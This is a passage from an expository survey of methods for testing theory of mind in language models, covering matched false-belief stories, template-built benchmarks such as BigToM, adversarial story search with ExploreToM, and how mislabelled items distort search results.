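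De Haan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the two hardest edits require a reader to picture the scene, which is easy for people and hard for models. Another explanation, suggested by Claude's reasoning, is that it followed a familiar pattern. It called the story a "classic false belief task", noted that Adu didn't know about the move, and never considered whether he could see the flower. This evidence is only suggestive, because written reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer.

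### What written reasoning changed

Claude scored 100% on the five easier edits with written reasoning and 70% without it. It scored 0% on the two hardest edits either way, so reasoning helped only where Claude already got some answers right without it.

Some of the 70% came from second attempts. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude first answered that Jake would believe his own label. Asked why, it changed its answer to toys and earned half marks. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach, but does not give it a new ability. This fits the results, but a firm test would need many more stories and repeated answers to each.

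Reasoning can also make a model too ready to assume that a character is mistaken. De Haan and colleagues reprint results by Kim and colleagues (2025) from ParaphrasedToMi, a set of reworded stories about moved objects. In some, the character is mistaken about where the object is, and in others the character is right. These are the scores of some older OpenAI models:

| Model | Character is mistaken | Character is right | Average |
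|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low reasoning effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high reasoning effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini solved almost every story in which the character was mistaken but fewer than a third of the others. Its average stayed at 64%, so the change isn't visible in the average alone. On a test with only false-belief stories, o3-mini at high effort would seem nearly perfect. Extra reasoning does not always have this effect, since o1 improved with effort on stories in which the character was right.

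### Words that suggest a mistake

A single verb can also affect whether readers think a character is mistaken. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models with openly available weights on 12 stories about moved objects. Each story had 16 versions, which varied four things independently:

- whether the character was there when the object moved
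- whether the last sentence said where the character "thinks" the object is or where the character "looks for" it
- which location the story mentioned first
- which location it mentioned last

The first of these is an ignorance contrast, and 14 of the 41 models responded to it reliably, all in the right direction. The best models chose the right location 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for the 613 people, who each completed one story. Accuracy tended to rise by about 8 points with each tenfold increase in model size. But the character's presence or absence affected people's answers more than those of any model.

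People and models were both more likely to choose the object's old location after "thinks" than after "looks for", and the effect was about the same size in each. For people, the odds of choosing it were about 2.8 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 73%. Trott and colleagues suggest that "John thinks the book is in the box" weakly implies that it isn't, because people often use "thinks" for beliefs that are uncertain or wrong. A model could learn this from text. On average, "thinks" makes false-belief stories easier and true-belief stories harder.

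Ullman's results for GPT-3.5 show the same pattern. When the question was about Mark, who had moved the cat himself, the model gave the old location 99% of the time after "thinks" but only 54% after "will look for". So the model's apparent failure to follow Mark's knowledge may have been partly a response to the verb. Testers should use the same verb in both halves of a pair, then repeat the pair with a different verb.

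Other words can have a similar effect. Hu and colleagues discuss a story about a hard drive of audio files whose label "confusingly" reads "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, so she should know what the drive contains. But "confusingly" has already led the reader to expect that someone will be confused. Even a plain detail can mislead, because readers assume that a writer mentions things for a reason. If the writer adds that Sam can't smell or taste what is in a transparent bag, a reader may wonder whether she has to rely on the label after all.

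### What these stories should measure

Hu and colleagues think that much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "having theory of mind". Kosinski's evidence is mainly that models give the same answers as people. Ullman edited the stories to test whether models reach those answers in a similar way to people. A model could give the same answers but reach them differently, so both sides could be right about the same model.

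Hu and colleagues want tests to focus on how a model infers beliefs and desires from behaviour. They compare a model that passes a familiar false-belief story to a robot that passes the mirror test. In that test, an animal with a red dot on its forehead shows that it recognises itself by touching the dot. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would reveal nothing about whether it recognised itself, and would not make the test useless for animals.

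They favour tests that vary what a character sees, wants and believes across many situations, such as the AGENT animations and BigToM, a set of stories generated from templates. They also recommend that testers list everything else a story requires, such as knowing what "transparent" means, and add control questions to check it. For the flower story, a control could ask whether someone standing in the doorway can see the top of the suitcase. A model that answered yes but still chose the chest would have got the physical fact right but failed to apply it to Adu.

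Their last recommendation is to use models that no longer change. Otherwise, a company can train its model on the published stories the model failed, so that it passes those without improving on others. Ullman had the same worry and deliberately did not publish a program for generating more edits. The models that Trott and colleagues tested no longer change, but they are much weaker than the best current models.

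Results on edited false-belief stories for models released in the second half of 2026 are hard to find. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used games instead of stories in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, and tested models available between August and October 2025. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted to opponents who reasoned at different depths, and did better than people. GPT-5's failure on the flower story is therefore weak evidence of a general inability to work out what others are thinking.

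## Matched sets generated from templates and added context

A larger test than de Haan and colleagues' would be less affected by any one odd sentence, but writing thousands of matched stories by hand is slow. Researchers can instead have a language model fill in a template whose parts combine into many versions, or they can collect single sentences of context that change what a reader concludes.

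### How BigToM assembles a story

BigToM is a set of 5,000 short questions about what a character believes or will do. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, built it in three steps:

1. They wrote a causal template, which lists the parts of a story and how they affect each other. What a character perceives shapes what she believes, and her beliefs and desires shape what she does.
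2. GPT-4 filled in the template 200 times, writing one sentence for each part.
3. The researchers combined the sentences into 25 versions of each story, called conditions.

One story is about Mei, a pearl diver who wants a pearl for her grandmother's birthday. She spots a promising oyster and believes that it contains a pearl. An octopus opens the oyster, revealing that there is no pearl inside, and swims away. The last sentence depends on the version:

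| Question | True-belief version | False-belief version |
|---|---|---|
| What does Mei believe? | She notices the octopus opening the oyster. Answer: it is empty | She does not notice. Answer: it contains a pearl |
| What will Mei do? | She notices. Answer: search for another oyster | She does not notice. Answer: dive for this one |
| What does Mei believe, given what she does? | She searches for another oyster. Answer: it is empty | She dives down to collect this one. Answer: it contains a pearl |

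The first two rows are ignorance contrasts. In the third, Mei's behaviour changes and the story omits what she noticed, so the reader has to infer it from her action.

These three questions, each in two versions, make six conditions. Including or omitting the sentence that states Mei's first belief doubles that to 12, and adding a control for each, in which a random event replaces the octopus, doubles it again to 24. In the 25th condition, the story stops before the event and the question is what Mei believes at that point.

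In the controls, a school of bright fish swims past, and Mei either notices or doesn't. This change is neutral because she should expect a pearl both times. A model that predicts a change of mind whenever a character notices something will therefore get the case where she notices wrong. But the controls may be too easy. In one, the question is whether a baker thinks a power cut has cooled his oven, although the story never mentions a power cut. A model can reject that possibility without using any information about what the baker knows.

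BigToM's stories say what Mei notices, so they do not test the step from seeing to knowing, which GPT-4 missed in Pi and colleagues' stories. Gandhi and colleagues regard errors at that step as failures to understand perception, not to reason about minds. They found that GPT-4 solved such stories once told that the character could see through the object. A similar hint did not help in Pi and colleagues' test, so the exact wording or the version of GPT-4 may matter.

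### Scoring both versions together

Gandhi and colleagues gave credit for a false-belief story only if the model also solved the true-belief version. Without this rule, a model that had missed that the oyster was empty would get credit for saying that Mei expects a pearl. These are the shares of pairs that models solved when the story stated Mei's first belief and the prompt gave no worked example. A model that guessed would solve 25%.

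| Model | Predicting belief | Predicting action | Inferring belief from action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Claude 1.3 | 59% | 42% | 15% |
| Claude 2 | 52% | 47% | 24% |
| LLaMA-65B | 41% | 46% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31% | 20% | 7% |

GPT-3.5 made opposite mistakes on the first two tasks. When predicting beliefs, it got 95% of the false-belief stories right but only 35% of the true-belief ones, because it usually repeated the belief stated earlier. When predicting actions, it got 22% of the false-belief stories right and 97% of the true-belief ones, because it usually chose the action that suited the real situation. Its average accuracy was similar on both tasks (65% and 60%), so the opposite mistakes can't be seen from the averages alone.

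Removing the sentences that state a character's first belief raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on true-belief stories from 35% to 81%. Such a sentence should make little difference in Mei's story, since readers can already work out that she expects a pearl.

Even GPT-4 had difficulty inferring a character's belief from her action. It got 62% of the true-belief stories and 77% of the false-belief stories right, but both versions right in only 40% of pairs. The two versions have opposite answers, so a model that gets exactly one right has given the same answer to both. GPT-4 gave the same answer about the character's belief in 62 + 77 − (2 × 40) = 59% of pairs, even though her action had changed.

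The 20 human participants got 82% of the true-belief and 72% of the false-belief versions right, so they solved both versions in between 54% and 72% of pairs. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the human errors to real uncertainty about what the character had learned. For example, Mei might look for another oyster without having seen the octopus. The participants had also seen a worked example. GPT-4 solved 49% of pairs when given one example and 65% when the example included the reasoning. The higher figure may partly reflect copying, because repeating the example's pattern is enough to solve most stories.

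GPT-4 wrote the stories it was tested on, which could have given it an advantage. To check, the researchers had Claude 2 fill in 30 more templates. GPT-4 got 86% of questions right on both sets, while Claude 2 got 68% right on its own stories and 71% on GPT-4's.

### Errors in the items

Gandhi and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the items contained errors of common sense. Some others are ambiguous. In one published item, wind blows a parcel containing a book off Azola's doorstep, and a neighbour replaces it with a parcel containing a scarf. Azola then retrieves the original parcel, and the question asks what she believes "the package" contains. The official answer is the scarf, but a reader could reasonably take "the package" to mean the parcel she has just retrieved.

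Errors like these limit the pair accuracy that a good reader can reach. If a perfect reader were marked wrong on 3% of items, each in a different pair, the highest possible pair accuracy would be 94%.

Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) later found a more systematic error in BigToM. For *Jev-ToM*, they selected 1,250 BigToM items, then removed 50 whose stories left out the event on which the official answer depended. The 1,250 items seem to be all 25 conditions of 50 templates, so the 50 faulty ones may all come from the condition in which the story stops before the event. If so, the error doesn't affect any of the pair scores above.

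Removing these items can't have changed overall scores much. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 85.1% on the remaining 1,200. Its score on all 1,250 would have been between 81.7% (if it got every removed item wrong) and 85.7% (if it got them all right).

A more serious problem is that an overall score of about 85% doesn't show how well a model does on pairs. Half of the remaining conditions would be controls, so a model that got every control right would need only 70% on the other items to reach 85% overall, and its pair accuracy could then be as low as 40%. The overall score also doesn't separate an old model from a much newer one, since GPT-3.5 scored 86.9% in the same comparison, slightly above GPT-5.6-Luna. *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models*, a 2026 paper, reports that even small models are now almost perfect at predicting beliefs or actions, but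 their accuracy still differs between true and false beliefs when they work backwards from an action.

### Adding a sentence that strengthens or weakens a conclusion

A template fixes in advance which facts can change. In *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) instead asked people to think of facts that would make a conclusion more or less likely. Each example has a premise P, a conclusion H and an added sentence U that is consistent with P. U is a strengthener if people would find H more likely after learning it, and a weakener if they would find H less likely.

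One of their examples is about a motive:

- **Premise:** someone has a pool party.
- **Conclusion:** she wanted to spend time with friends.
- **Strengthener:** it was her birthday.
- **Weakener:** she was having a family reunion.

A weakener doesn't have to overturn the conclusion. In the earlier example, a moderately long queue for curry weakened the conclusion that Maya prefers soup, lowering its probability from 0.88 to 0.66, but that conclusion was still more likely than not.

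Five people wrote sentences to strengthen or weaken each conclusion, and three others rated each sentence on a scale from "weakens a lot" to "strengthens a lot". For everyday events such as the pool party, the raters agreed with the writer on 87% of strengtheners but only 69% of weakeners. They thought 11% of the intended weakeners made the conclusion more likely, and disagreed with each other about another 18%. A tester therefore can't assume that a sentence weakens a conclusion just because its writer meant it to.

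Some of the added sentences also gave away the answer. RoBERTa, the 2019 language model that Srikanth and colleagues later tested on reworded versions of such problems, classified 78.3% of the sentences about everyday events correctly when it saw the whole problem, 77.7% without the premise, and 65.2% when it saw only the added sentence. Guessing would get about 50%. So even without knowing that anyone had held a party, it could usually tell that a family reunion counts against wanting to see friends. As with the word "empty" in the canteen stories, a tester can keep the added sentence from giving away the answer by reversing its effect in half of the items. A family reunion weakens the conclusion that the host wanted to see friends but strengthens the conclusion that she wanted to see relatives.

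### Finding context that changes moral judgments

*ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to ask questions that bring out facts affecting whether an action is acceptable. For example, whether it is acceptable to offer someone coffee depends on whether that person is a colleague or a toddler. For each question, a second model generated one answer that would make the action more acceptable and one that would make it less so. Delphi, a model that rates actions as bad, OK or good, then rated the action with each answer added. The question's reward was higher when the two ratings were further apart, so "Who did you offer it to?" should get a higher reward than "When did you offer it?"

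People could think of both an answer supporting their first judgment and one reversing it for 44% of ClarifyDelphi's questions and 37% of simple "why" questions. Another method generated many questions and picked the one that most divided Delphi's judgments. Answers to its questions reversed Delphi's judgments more often than answers to ClarifyDelphi's did (33% against 25%), but people could think of both kinds of answer for only 35% of its questions. A context that changes a model's judgment may therefore leave people's judgments unchanged.

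*What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents 578,000 contexts for 115,000 actions. For example, setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable when the aim is revenge. GPT-3 wrote the first contexts, and a filter trained on people's ratings of a sample removed the bad ones. A smaller model was trained on the contexts that passed, then trained again on the best of the new contexts it generated.

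People judged 85.9% of the contexts in a sample from the final collection valid. The rate was 84.2% for contexts meant to make an action more acceptable and 87.6% for those meant to make it less acceptable. If a tester paired one of each at random, both would be valid about 74% of the time (0.842 × 0.876). The filter might also have removed valid but subtle contexts, as happened when Tang and Qu used models to check grammar pairs.

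These contexts are less controlled than the vignettes on blame, in which each slot holds one kind of fact. "To get revenge" adds a motive, but it also suggests a victim and a plan. If a model judges the barbecue and revenge contexts differently from how people do, the tester can't tell which of these facts caused the difference.

### Revising a conclusion and holding firm

People can disagree about whether a fact weakens a conclusion, but in a formal puzzle a program can calculate the answer. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine models on puzzles about invented things. In a simple puzzle of this kind, a model might be told that kitylus normally glow and that Deraw is a kitylu. It should conclude that Deraw glows, withdraw this conclusion if it learns that Deraw is an exception, and keep it if it learns something irrelevant. The model receives one fact at a time and has to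 give its conclusion after each.

The researchers took conclusions the model already accepted, measured its accuracy when a new fact supported the conclusion, and subtracted its accuracy when a new fact defeated it. A large gap means that the model handles supporting facts well but often fails to revise its conclusion. The second column covers puzzles in which members of a category inherit its properties unless something blocks them.

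| Model | Gap on "normally" rules | Gap on inherited properties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 points | 25 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 points | 0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 points | 30 points |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 1 point | 7 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 points | 25 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 points | 48 points |

When a new fact defeated its conclusion from a "normally" rule, GPT-5.1 answered correctly only 3.5% of the time. On puzzles with branching categories, it wrongly changed its answer after fewer than 1% of irrelevant facts, compared with 36% for Llama-3.1-8B. A test that added only irrelevant facts would not have revealed GPT-5.1's failure to revise.

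Some models identified facts that counted against their conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway. GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4% of defeating facts as "weakening" but gave the right conclusion after only 20.3% of them. Keeping a weakened conclusion could be sensible in everyday reasoning, since it may still be the most likely one, but it was a mistake under the rules of these puzzles.

The tone of the facts and the order of the questions also affected the models' answers. When a conclusion had already been defeated, Llama-3.1-70B still labelled 83.9% of irrelevant but negative-sounding facts as "weakening". Asking about a fact's effect before asking for the conclusion cut Gemma-4-31B's accuracy at recognising weakening facts from 97% to 26%.

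Sadhu and colleagues compared models' answers with the rules and did not test people, so their results don't show where models depart from human readings. Invented words stop models from relying on remembered facts, but they also remove the everyday knowledge that readers use to interpret behaviour.

### Passing the test without reading minds

A program could answer BigToM's questions about belief by checking whether the character noticed the change. If Mei noticed, the answer is the oyster's new state; otherwise, it is the old one. The program would need no information about what Mei wants and no concept of belief. Testers often fail to look for such shortcuts. Soubki and Rambow (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, surveyed 16 studies of theory of mind in language models. Almost all checked for problems that people can spot, but fewer than half checked for patterns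 in the data.

Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, studied how much of a test's difficulty comes from keeping track of events. They had GPT-4o turn each story into a starting scene and a list of simple actions, such as "move", "open" and "tell". An ordinary program carried out the actions one by one and recorded where everything was and what each character had seen or heard. It skipped impossible actions, such as picking up an object from another room. GPT-4o then used this record to answer the question.

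They tried this on MMToM-QA, the test about a person searching a flat, and MuMa-ToM, which involves several people:

| Method | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4o with the list of actions | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o with the program's full record | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| People | 82.5% | 93.5% |

On FANToM, a test about who heard what in a conversation, GPT-4o scored 80.0% when given the full record, while people scored 87.5%. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose marks on these tests mainly because they misread the events or lose track of them, and that they have much less difficulty reasoning about beliefs than their ordinary scores suggest.

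Most of the improvement on MMToM-QA came from questions about what the person wanted. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 85.7% on these questions, and from 85.3% to 91.0% on questions about beliefs. With a reliable record of what someone had seen and done, GPT-4o could usually infer the goal, which supports the researchers' explanation.

However, the program does some of the reasoning about other people. One of its rules is that someone who opens a container sees what is inside, and the record lists what each person has seen. Pi and colleagues would count the step from seeing to knowing as part of theory of mind. The results therefore show that a program can do some of the task, but not that the task involves no reasoning about minds.

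Yi and colleagues examined 40 of the remaining errors and traced 13 to a wrong or incomplete record and 27 to faulty reasoning about beliefs or alternatives. In one story, Karen opens a microwave that contains a bag of chips, then closes it without taking them. GPT-4o concluded that she was looking for chips. The record was correct, but GPT-4o failed to see that someone who wanted the chips would probably have taken them.

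Yi and colleagues did not test models on BigToM, which they consider saturated because GPT-4o had scored 82% and Gemini 2.0 86%. Like the later scores, these totals don't show how many pairs the models solved. Yi and colleagues do credit BigToM with requiring more general knowledge than tests built from a short list of actions, since a reader has to know, for example, why an empty oyster is no use to a pearl diver.

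They recommend that tests of belief reasoning include questions that models still get wrong even when given a correct record of events. A tester could apply this to pairs by adding a line about what Mei has seen to both versions of her story. If a model solved the pair only with that line, it probably had trouble tracking what she saw. If it still gave the same answer to both versions, it was failing to infer what she believed from what she saw.

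## Automated search for stories that models misread

Templates can generate thousands of pairs, but a good model will read most of them as people do. An adversarial search automatically looks for items that a given model gets wrong, so that the tester can concentrate on those. It finds failures quickly, but it also picks up items that only look like failures because the answer key is wrong.

### The search problem

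The tester wants to find the stories that the model is most likely to read differently from a person chosen at random. Asking the model costs very little, but getting human readings means paying people, and a search may go through thousands of stories. With ten judges per story, 10,000 candidate stories would need 100,000 human judgments.

Testers therefore use something easier to obtain than H(x) while the search is running. One option is a program that tracks what each character knows. It never makes tracking mistakes, but it relies on its author's rules about what people notice. If the rule is that everyone in a room sees what happens there, the program will wrongly conclude that a man asleep on the sofa saw it.

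A second model can judge any story, but it may share the target model's mistakes, and the search will then miss them. When the second model is wrong and the target is right, the search records a failure that never happened. (A tester can also collect controversial stimuli, items on which two models give opposite answers, and ask people only about those.)

A panel of three people is closer to H(x), but three people will sometimes agree on an unusual answer by chance, and a search that tries enough items will find items where this happened.

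Some test builders use both a human panel and a model to check items. *ToMATO* (2025) kept a question only if most of the crowdworkers and GPT-4o mini judged it valid. *CogToM* (2026) revised or discarded items on which human annotators and GPT-5.1 had given different answers. These checks catch faulty items but, like the model checks on grammar pairs, can also remove the items a tester most needs.

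### Searches with people in the loop

The best-known early searches relied on people to write the items. For Adversarial NLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, paid writers tried to write sentences that a current model would misjudge, and other people checked the ones that succeeded. The researchers then trained stronger models and repeated the process. Dynabench, a website launched in 2020, collected items this way for several language tasks. In AdaTest, from 2022, a language model did much of the writing by proposing tests similar to those that had already exposed failures, and a person decided which were valid.

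In all three, people judged the items, so the search could go no faster than they could read. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes ExploreToM, a program that needs no people during the search.

### How ExploreToM builds a story

An ExploreToM story begins as a list of actions in a small artificial language. Characters can enter or leave a room, put an object in a container, take it to another room, or change it, for example by salting an apple. They can also tell each other where something is or chat about a topic, either privately or in front of everyone in the room. A language model supplies names, rooms and objects that fit together.

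Each action updates records of what is true, what each character believes, and what each character thinks the others believe. When Beth leaves the kitchen, for example, everyone there learns she has gone and knows that the others have learned it too. Anyone elsewhere still believes she is in the kitchen. The researchers wrote these rules by hand, but one rule can cover many actions. Peeling an apple and covering it in chocolate both change it visibly, so they have the same effect on beliefs.

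In one of the published stories, David and Sarah are in a study room, where Sarah puts a prototype in a metal filing cabinet. David leaves and Mark comes in. Mark then moves the prototype to a wooden chest. The rules give these records:

| Latest action | Where the prototype is | Where David believes it is | Where Sarah believes it is | Where Sarah thinks David believes it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
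| Sarah puts it in the cabinet | Cabinet | Cabinet | Cabinet | Cabinet |
| David leaves | Cabinet | Cabinet | Cabinet | Cabinet |
| Mark moves it to the chest | Chest | Cabinet | Chest | Cabinet |

The program turns these records into questions and answers without using a language model. GPT-4o correctly answered that David would search the cabinet and that Mark would search the chest. But it wrongly answered that Sarah would search the cabinet, although she had never left the room.

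The language also allows a character to watch in secret or miss something while distracted. If David saw on a security camera that Mark had moved the prototype, David would believe it was in the chest, while Sarah would still think David believed it was in the cabinet.

Sclar and colleagues call a question "interesting" if its answer depends on which character it is about, as it does for David and Sarah. When they randomly generated stories in which characters only came, went and moved objects, only 13% to 32% of the stories allowed any interesting questions, depending on the number of people and moves.

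### Steering towards the hard stories

The program builds each story with A* ("A star"), a standard method for finding a cheap route through a large number of possibilities. It gives every partial story s a cost and continues with the cheapest:

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here g(s) is the share of questions about s that the target model answers correctly, so a story that confuses the model is cheap. The second term estimates how hard it will be to finish the story in the form the tester asked for, such as one with three people and two rooms. The program tries 50 random continuations and calculates:

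h(s) = 0.1 × (1 − share of continuations that meet the request)

Suppose the model answers 50% of the questions about one partial story correctly, and 40 of the story's 50 continuations meet the request. The story's total is 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.52. For a second story, the model answers 45% correctly, but only 5 of the 50 continuations meet the request, so the total is 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54. The program continues with the first story because its total is lower, even though the second is currently harder for the model.

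The program adds three actions at a time, up to 15, and can evaluate 50 partial stories for each finished one. On a road map, A* finds the shortest route as long as h never overestimates the distance left. That guarantee does not hold for stories, because a model's accuracy can rise or fall as a story grows, and the program evaluates only some of the possible continuations.

A language model can then turn the finished skeleton into prose, one action at a time. In the study-room story, Mark sits by the window thinking about new ideas before he moves the prototype. After each step, a model checks that the beliefs in the record still hold.

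### How the target models did

Sclar and colleagues ran separate searches against GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. They sorted the stories into 18 groups of 90 according to which actions were allowed. On questions about what a character believes, GPT-4o averaged 38% accuracy across the groups. Its accuracy was as low as 9% in the group where objects moved between containers and rooms, and reached 77% in the group where characters chatted privately. Llama's lowest score was 0%.

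Much of the difficulty had little to do with differences in what characters think. Across the stories found by the search, GPT-4o correctly answered 58% of the "interesting" questions, to which characters would give different answers, but only 37% of the questions to which every character would give the same answer. The second kind only required it to keep track of events. Yi and colleagues also found that models made many errors because they failed to do this.

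A* search produced stories that were only 2 percentage points harder for Llama than those found by generating many stories and keeping the hardest, though the A* stories were also shorter by 1.6 actions on average. Both methods were allowed the same number of accuracy checks. A tester who finds A* awkward to set up would lose little by generating and filtering stories instead.

Another way to save effort is to stop querying the target model. In *OSCToM*, Srishty, Sakkhi and colleagues (2026) trained six small models to imitate Llama-3.3-70B's ratings of stories, which cut the time per story from about 14 seconds to under 50 milliseconds. But the ratings measure features such as deception and layers of belief, so a search that uses them finds stories that look complicated, whether or not any particular model misreads them.

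Stories found with one model were also difficult for others. The table shows accuracy on a random sample of questions about beliefs, including beliefs about other people's beliefs, which the search had not targeted:

| Model used in the search | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 57% | 68% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 61% | 32% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68% | 74% | 30% |

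Each model scored lowest on the stories chosen to be hard for it, by 2 to 13 points. The comparison included no randomly chosen stories, so it can't show how much of the remaining difficulty came from the search.

Turning the skeletons into prose raised average accuracy by 12 points, to 61%. In one group, accuracy rose from 12% to 73%. Sclar and colleagues found that the added prose sometimes made the characters' beliefs more explicit. Selection may also have contributed, because a story chosen because a model failed on one exact wording will tend to look easier in any other. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, found the opposite effect on published ExploreToM stories, where GPT-4o scored 67% on skeletons and 62% on prose.

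### Training on the stories

If the stories exposed a general weakness, training on them should improve results on other tests. Sclar and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 79,700 ExploreToM questions. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi, a test about moved objects, and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, which covers long chains of beliefs about beliefs. It rose from 75% to 81% on BigToM but stayed close to zero on FANToM, which uses long conversations.

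Later experiments with other models were less encouraging. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, trained a small Qwen model on ExploreToM by three methods. With each method, its ExploreToM score rose from 49.5% to over 93%, but its Hi-ToM score fell from 38.5% to below 33%. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, found that training a larger Qwen model on ExploreToM lowered its FANToM accuracy from 27% to 14.5%.

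Zhong and colleagues blame shortcuts, which they found in ExploreToM and three of the seven other tests they audited. Lu and colleagues left ExploreToM's yes-or-no questions out of their training data because they found the answers too unbalanced.

A search could cause this kind of imbalance. If the target model answers "yes" too often, the questions it fails will mostly be ones where the correct answer is "no". Another model could then do well by always answering "no". So a question that one model fails doesn't necessarily require reasoning about minds.

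### How newer models do

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) used ExploreToM's action language to write stories without searching for hard ones. A model passed a story only if it answered every question about it correctly. On 440 tasks involving false beliefs, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, passed 10%. GPT-5 passed 77%, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both passed 81%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 84%.

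The missing search can't explain the gap between Claude 3 Haiku and the rest, because they all answered the same questions. Slater and colleagues point out that it may partly explain why the newer models' scores are so much higher than those Sclar and colleagues reported. GPT-5 also did better than GPT-4o on a simple false-belief task in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). GPT-5 put almost all its confidence on the container where the character believed the object was, while GPT-4o put 43% there in one condition and about 77% in others. Scores from an ExploreToM search aimed at a model from 2026 are hard to find.

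### EnactToM and tasks that evolve

A fixed set of stories becomes easier as models improve. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by basing new tasks largely on ones that models have failed. In these tasks, two or more AI agents share a simulated house, but each has private information, access to only some of the rooms and a limited number of messages. One may have to put an object on a table that only another agent can identify. A coding agent writes the new tasks after seeing examples. Tasks that GPT-5.4, a Claude Sonnet model or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed made up 80% of the examples for the standard set and 90% for the hard set.

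None of the seven models completed any task in the hard set in all three attempts. Gemini-Pro's average single-attempt success rate fell from 39.2% on the standard tasks to 6.7% on the hard ones. But the rate for DeepSeek-v3.2, one of the models whose failures guided the writing, rose from 2.5% to 8.3%.

The agents also answered questions about what their partners knew. Average accuracy across the models was higher on the hard set than on the standard set, at about 45% and 19% respectively. The process had selected for failures to act, which did not make the questions about beliefs harder.

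Every task also had to pass a trial in which all the agents knew all the secrets. When Juneja and colleagues left this step out, 51% of the tasks were impossible even with full information. A model would fail those tasks however well it understood its partners.

### When a search finds mistakes in the labels

The same thing can happen with stories. A search keeps items on which the model's answer differs from the label, and the two can differ because the model is wrong or because the label is. Suppose that every question has two possible answers, 1% of the labels are wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the model's. A search through 10,000 stories would then find:

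| Stories the model misreads | Apparent failures found | Share caused by wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,080 | 8% |
| 2% | 296 | 33% |
| 0.5% | 149 | 67% |

In every row, the model would score 0% on the items the search found, even though it reads 99.5% of stories correctly in the last row. Labels that were reliable enough for testing a weak model may be too unreliable for testing a strong one.

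The labels on ExploreToM's skeletons seem accurate enough for testing the models of 2024. A human checker agreed with the program's answers to 99 of 100 questions, drawn from 12 of the searched stories. The true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, but GPT-4o's answers differed from the labels far more often than that. For the prose versions, agreement fell to 89%. If the models' answers had matched the human checker's on all of the other 11%, wrong labels would account for more than a quarter of the models' apparent errors. Sclar and colleagues use the prose versions only for training.

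Random variation in the model's answers causes a similar problem. If a model answers five questions on each of 50 equally difficult stories, and gets each question right 80% of the time, there is a 95% chance that it will get no more than two right on at least one story. A search would choose that story and record a score of 40% or less, but if the tester asked the questions again, the expected score would be 80%.

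A model's score on stories found by search does not measure how often it misreads people, because the search favours stories that the model fails. This is true even if the labels are perfect and the model always gives the same answers. To measure how often the model misreads people, the tester needs random cases, as with Ben's lunches.

### Checking what a search returns

The most direct remedy is to collect new human judgments after the search. In the second row of the table, ten judges for each apparent failure would require 2,960 judgments instead of 100,000. The judges should not see the label or the model's answer. They should also be new, because asking an earlier panel again could repeat the mistake if its unusual answers helped select the items. The tester should include some stories that the model seemed to read correctly, since a wrong label can also hide a failure.

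New judgments also show how well ordinary readers do. The 99% agreement shows that the program's answers are defensible, but not that most people would give them. People made mistakes on such questions about the stories by Trott and colleagues. If many readers also answer "the filing cabinet" to the question about Sarah, GPT-4o's answer is closer to the human reference than the program's.

The fairest comparison is between models that played no part in the search. GPT-4o scored 61% on the stories selected against it and 68% on those selected against Llama, so ranking the two models on either set alone would favour one of them. But a story that several models fail may be mislabelled, because a wrong label counts against every model that reads the story correctly.

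Neutral changes can show whether a failure depends on the wording. In the study-room story, the tester could replace the chest with a drawer, rename the characters, and ask each question several times. If GPT-4o still answers that Sarah will go to the first container, the error is unlikely to come from one particular phrase or a random answer. The tester could then add a deciding change by having Sarah leave with David, which makes the first container the right answer for her. If a model gives that answer in both versions, its answer doesn't depend on whether she was there. The program can label all these versions at almost no cost, so the tester has to pay people only for the pairs where the failure persists.

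## Items on which two models disagree, put to people

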